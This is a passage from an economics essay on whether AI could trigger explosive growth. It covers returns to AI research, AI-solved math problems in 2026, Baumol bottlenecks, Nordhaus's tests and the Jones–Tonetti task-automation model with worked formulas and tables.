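The β of software research matters a great deal because this may be the first kind of research that AI can do alone. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. A value of one means that doubling the research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so if AI does all the research, progress continues at a steady pace. If the value is above one, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. The equivalent figure for the American economy is only about 0.32.

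In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give estimates of λ/β for AI research of 1.2 to 1.9. If λ is one, β is between about 0.5 and 0.8, lower than the value Davidson and colleagues use. Software progress could then accelerate by itself, even without better chips, once AI did between 53% and 83% of the research tasks.

These estimates are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they argue that experiments are the best way to improve them. Much of the difficulty is that research effort and technology both follow smooth trends, which many combinations of λ and β fit about equally well. *Estimating Idea Production* found the same problem in the national figures. The estimates also treat researchers as the main input, although AI research needs computing power for experiments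 too. An estimate of 1.2 is close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it offers early evidence of what happens when AI supplies research labour and there are few other bottlenecks. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

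The year showed how quickly a company can assemble a research workforce. According to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. People may have contributed more than this suggests. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

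For premise 3, this is strong evidence that AI can do research in at least one field. It also shows that many problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades could still be solved with enough effort.

Solving 32 problems in six months is 16 times the previous record rate, but it is weaker evidence about β, because estimating diminishing returns also requires knowing how much research effort grew. Returns have hardly diminished if effort grew 16-fold, but they have diminished steeply if it grew a thousandfold. Part of the burst may also come from AI quickly clearing a backlog of problems that suit it, leaving the harder ones. The pace over the next few years will be more informative.

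Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, often without any person reading it. But someone has to make and test a new drug or battery to find out whether it works.

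## Whether slowly improving inputs hold back the whole economy

When one sector of an economy improves faster than another, its products become cheaper, and spending can shift towards the slower sector. William Baumol argued in the 1960s that this shift pulls growth in the whole economy down towards the slower sector's rate. Economists call this Baumol's effect.

For example, a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and firms use far more computing than before. Yet Jones and Tonetti find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the share of American business income attributed to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%.

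If AI followed the same pattern, it could become almost free and still raise growth very little. Explosive growth therefore requires that AI replace people in nearly everything they do (premise 3) and that no other essential input lag behind (premise 5).

### When growth accelerates and when it slows

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of an article published in 2021, models an economy that combines information with other inputs, such as labour, energy and natural resources. Information technology improves quickly and the other inputs slowly. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and the other inputs. If σ is below one, information's share of income shrinks, and growth falls towards the rate at which the slow inputs improve. If σ is above one, firms shift their spending to information capital until it accounts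 for almost all the input to production.

In that second case, growth accelerates without limit because output depends almost entirely on something people can both build and improve. Suppose a society reinvests a fifth of its output, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. The capital stock then grows by 8% a year before wear and tear. If better technology doubles the output from each dollar of capital, the growth rate rises to 16%, and further improvements raise it again.

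Nordhaus finds that only substitution in production can make growth rise without limit. If consumers switch readily to the goods that improve fastest, growth rises to the rate of the fast sector and stays there.

Even then, the explosion can be slow to arrive. In Nordhaus's simulation, it takes about 70 years with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year. The delay is long because income shifts slowly from labour to capital when σ is only a little above one. In a model of this kind, the ratio of capital's income to labour's equals the ratio of effective capital to effective labour, raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, which here is 0.2. A 10% rise in effective capital relative to labour therefore raises the income ratio by only about 2%.

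### Looking for signs in American data

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data to see whether such an explosion was approaching. In the 2017 draft, four were negative or ambiguous. The other two were positive, but if the trends of the time continued, growth would not reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year for at least a century.

Newer figures are also mixed. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the yearly rise in output per hour at the low end of its range over the past two years. But capital's share of income is rising. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), so 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The table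 compares four signs of acceleration with the evidence.

| Sign of acceleration | American evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | Across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, they tended to spend a shrinking share on them | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.1% in the latest year, low for the past two years | No |
| Computers earn a growing share of business income | About 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% recently | No |
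| Capital earns a growing share of business income | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 | Yes |

The rise in the capital share is weak evidence by itself. Higher profits from reduced competition would also raise it, and the half of national income that doesn't go to employees includes business taxes and the earnings of the self-employed. If capital's share of business income kept rising as fast as it has since 2000, it would take about a century to reach 80%.

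But extrapolating like this could give a warning much too late. In Nordhaus's model the shift towards capital speeds up, so a straight line through the early years overestimates the wait. σ can also change, as it does for a taxi company once software can drive. The tests are better evidence that an explosion has not begun than that one is a century away.

### How much a bottleneck can cost

Jones and Tonetti build the leading model of slow growth under AI. In their model, production consists of many tasks. Machines can replace people completely within each task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite for the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because firms facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital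 look like a better substitute for labour.

They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would make the economy less than 1% larger. Cognitive work is about a third of GDP by their estimate, and infinite productivity there would raise output by about 19% (the March 2026 draft prints 18%). Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026) has a newer version of the calculation. As the journal's managing editor describes it in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, now taken to be half of all inputs, and GDP again rises by 19%. The formula gives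 the same result if σ is 0.2.

The next table applies the formula to other cases. Each entry is the number by which output is multiplied.

| Share of GDP from the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

When AI does only a small part of the work, the gain is small for every value of σ in the table. The gain depends heavily on σ when AI does nearly all the work, and nobody has estimated σ for an economy like that.

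### Two simulated futures

The formula leaves out the feedback loop because it holds ideas constant. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation includes the loop. Higher output funds research, which improves machines, and the improved machines then take over more tasks. The simulation's parameter for diminishing returns to research, β = 3, comes from Bloom and colleagues.

They also needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. No such data existed, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

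Using ChatGPT's answers, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but repetition would not reveal a bias common to all of ChatGPT's answers.

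In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern for American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. The feedback loop is slightly too weak for growth to accelerate forever, but it is so close to the threshold that growth approaches 19% a year in the far future.

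In the second scenario, all machines improve as fast as the computer industry's have. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In Jones's newer results, from May 2026 slides for a talk with the same title as the journal article, growth reaches 13% in 2040 in the fast scenario, while the slow one hardly changes.

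Jones and Tonetti call both scenarios extremes and say the future will probably mix them. The fast scenario starts with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. Nobody could therefore use growth statistics to learn in time which of the two was coming.

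### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues, whose explosion condition assumed that σ between tasks was one, also consider lower values. They reply to the bottleneck objection that growth can still explode if automation removes the bottlenecks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations show how fast that would have to be. When the capital share is stable and other sources of productivity growth are negligible,

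growth in income per person = q + x/(1−σ),

where q is the rate at which people get better at their tasks and x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation helps because it frees workers for the tasks that are left. If machines take over half of those tasks, twice as many people are available for each of the others.

With σ at 0.3, the historical x of 1.7% adds about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 30% requires an x of about 21%, so the set of tasks that still need people would have to halve about every three years, rather than every 40 as at the historical pace. The equation also assumes that displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs, which would be difficult at that speed.

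Several replies to Jones and Tonetti give reasons to expect a much higher x. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in their model new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that in practice companies would aim their research at a task that holds back the whole economy, because automating it would be very profitable. Coey also objects that the model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce, and that its parameters are fitted to decades in which AI could do very little. These are good reasons to doubt the slow scenario, but Coey doesn't calculate how much faster growth would be, and admits that building a model with these features is far harder than suggesting one.

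Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a more definite forecast, that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. The post attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's results mostly to their low σ. But the main disagreement is about how soon robots will work. In the equation above, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the effect of a given pace of automation by only 60%, whereas moving from the historical pace to the blogger's would increase the effect many times over.

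Some historical evidence supports the slower view. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. The tasks not yet automated at any time also tend to be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

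Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review many growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (revised 2025) and conclude that automating the production of goods and services is enough to raise growth greatly, even if people remain essential to research. This answers the claim that research would be the bottleneck, but the increase in growth would still require nearly complete automation of everything else.

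### Bottlenecks that remain after automation

The only inputs in Jones and Tonetti's model are capital and labour. Once machines can do every task, nothing limits output, so income becomes infinite. A real economy would still need land, energy and minerals.

If such inputs account for 5% of GDP, their supply is fixed and σ is 0.3, infinite amounts of everything else would make the economy only 3.6 times larger. On the strict hyperbola, growth reaches 30% only when the economy is ten times its present size, so this limit would stop it well before then. But the limit applies to the level of output, not its growth rate, and an economy could grow by 30% a year for about five years before it was 3.6 times larger. People could also raise the limit by using land and energy more efficiently or by finding more energy, as they have in the past. Fixed inputs are therefore a stronger objection to decades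 of explosive growth than to a short burst.

Checking AI's work could be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, prevents a singularity. If those percentages are shares of cost and σ is 0.3, output can still grow about sevenfold under the formula before oversight stops further growth. Whether the last 1% must stay human also varies by field, since no program can check a business strategy the way a computer checks a proof.

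### Computing power as a limit on AI research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), not to be confused with Tonetti's co-author Charles Jones, applies the same reasoning to tasks within research. If σ between research tasks is 0.5 and a laboratory's budget is fixed, his formula implies that using AI for half the tasks would allow at most four times the progress people could make alone, however capable the AI became. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the limit would be a hundred times. Beyond a certain point, extending AI to more tasks helps far more than making it better at those it already does.

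Research on AI itself also needs computing power for experiments. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more efficient software has the role of population growth in older growth models, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Those researchers would still have to share the chips available for experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI progress can already accelerate without more computing power or more people. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. Progress sustains its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers'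 work. That figure has been rising and may be close to 15%, but a shortage of chips, data or human judgement could lower it again.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on chips. It uses 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ between research labour and computing power in two ways.

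The first estimate treats all computing power alike. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms shifted their spending heavily towards it, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, a growing AI workforce could make up for a fixed supply of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

The second version assumes that useful experiments must be close in scale to the largest current models. As those models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The firms still spent a growing share of their money on computing, so the estimated σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software progress could then explode on a fixed supply of chips only if ideas got easier to find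 as the field advanced, and in that case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. The first has better data. The second fits the observations more closely, but they had no separate figures on research computing, so they assumed that each firm always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That makes the number of large experiments the same for every firm in every year, although the second estimate is supposed to show how firms traded off experiments against researchers.
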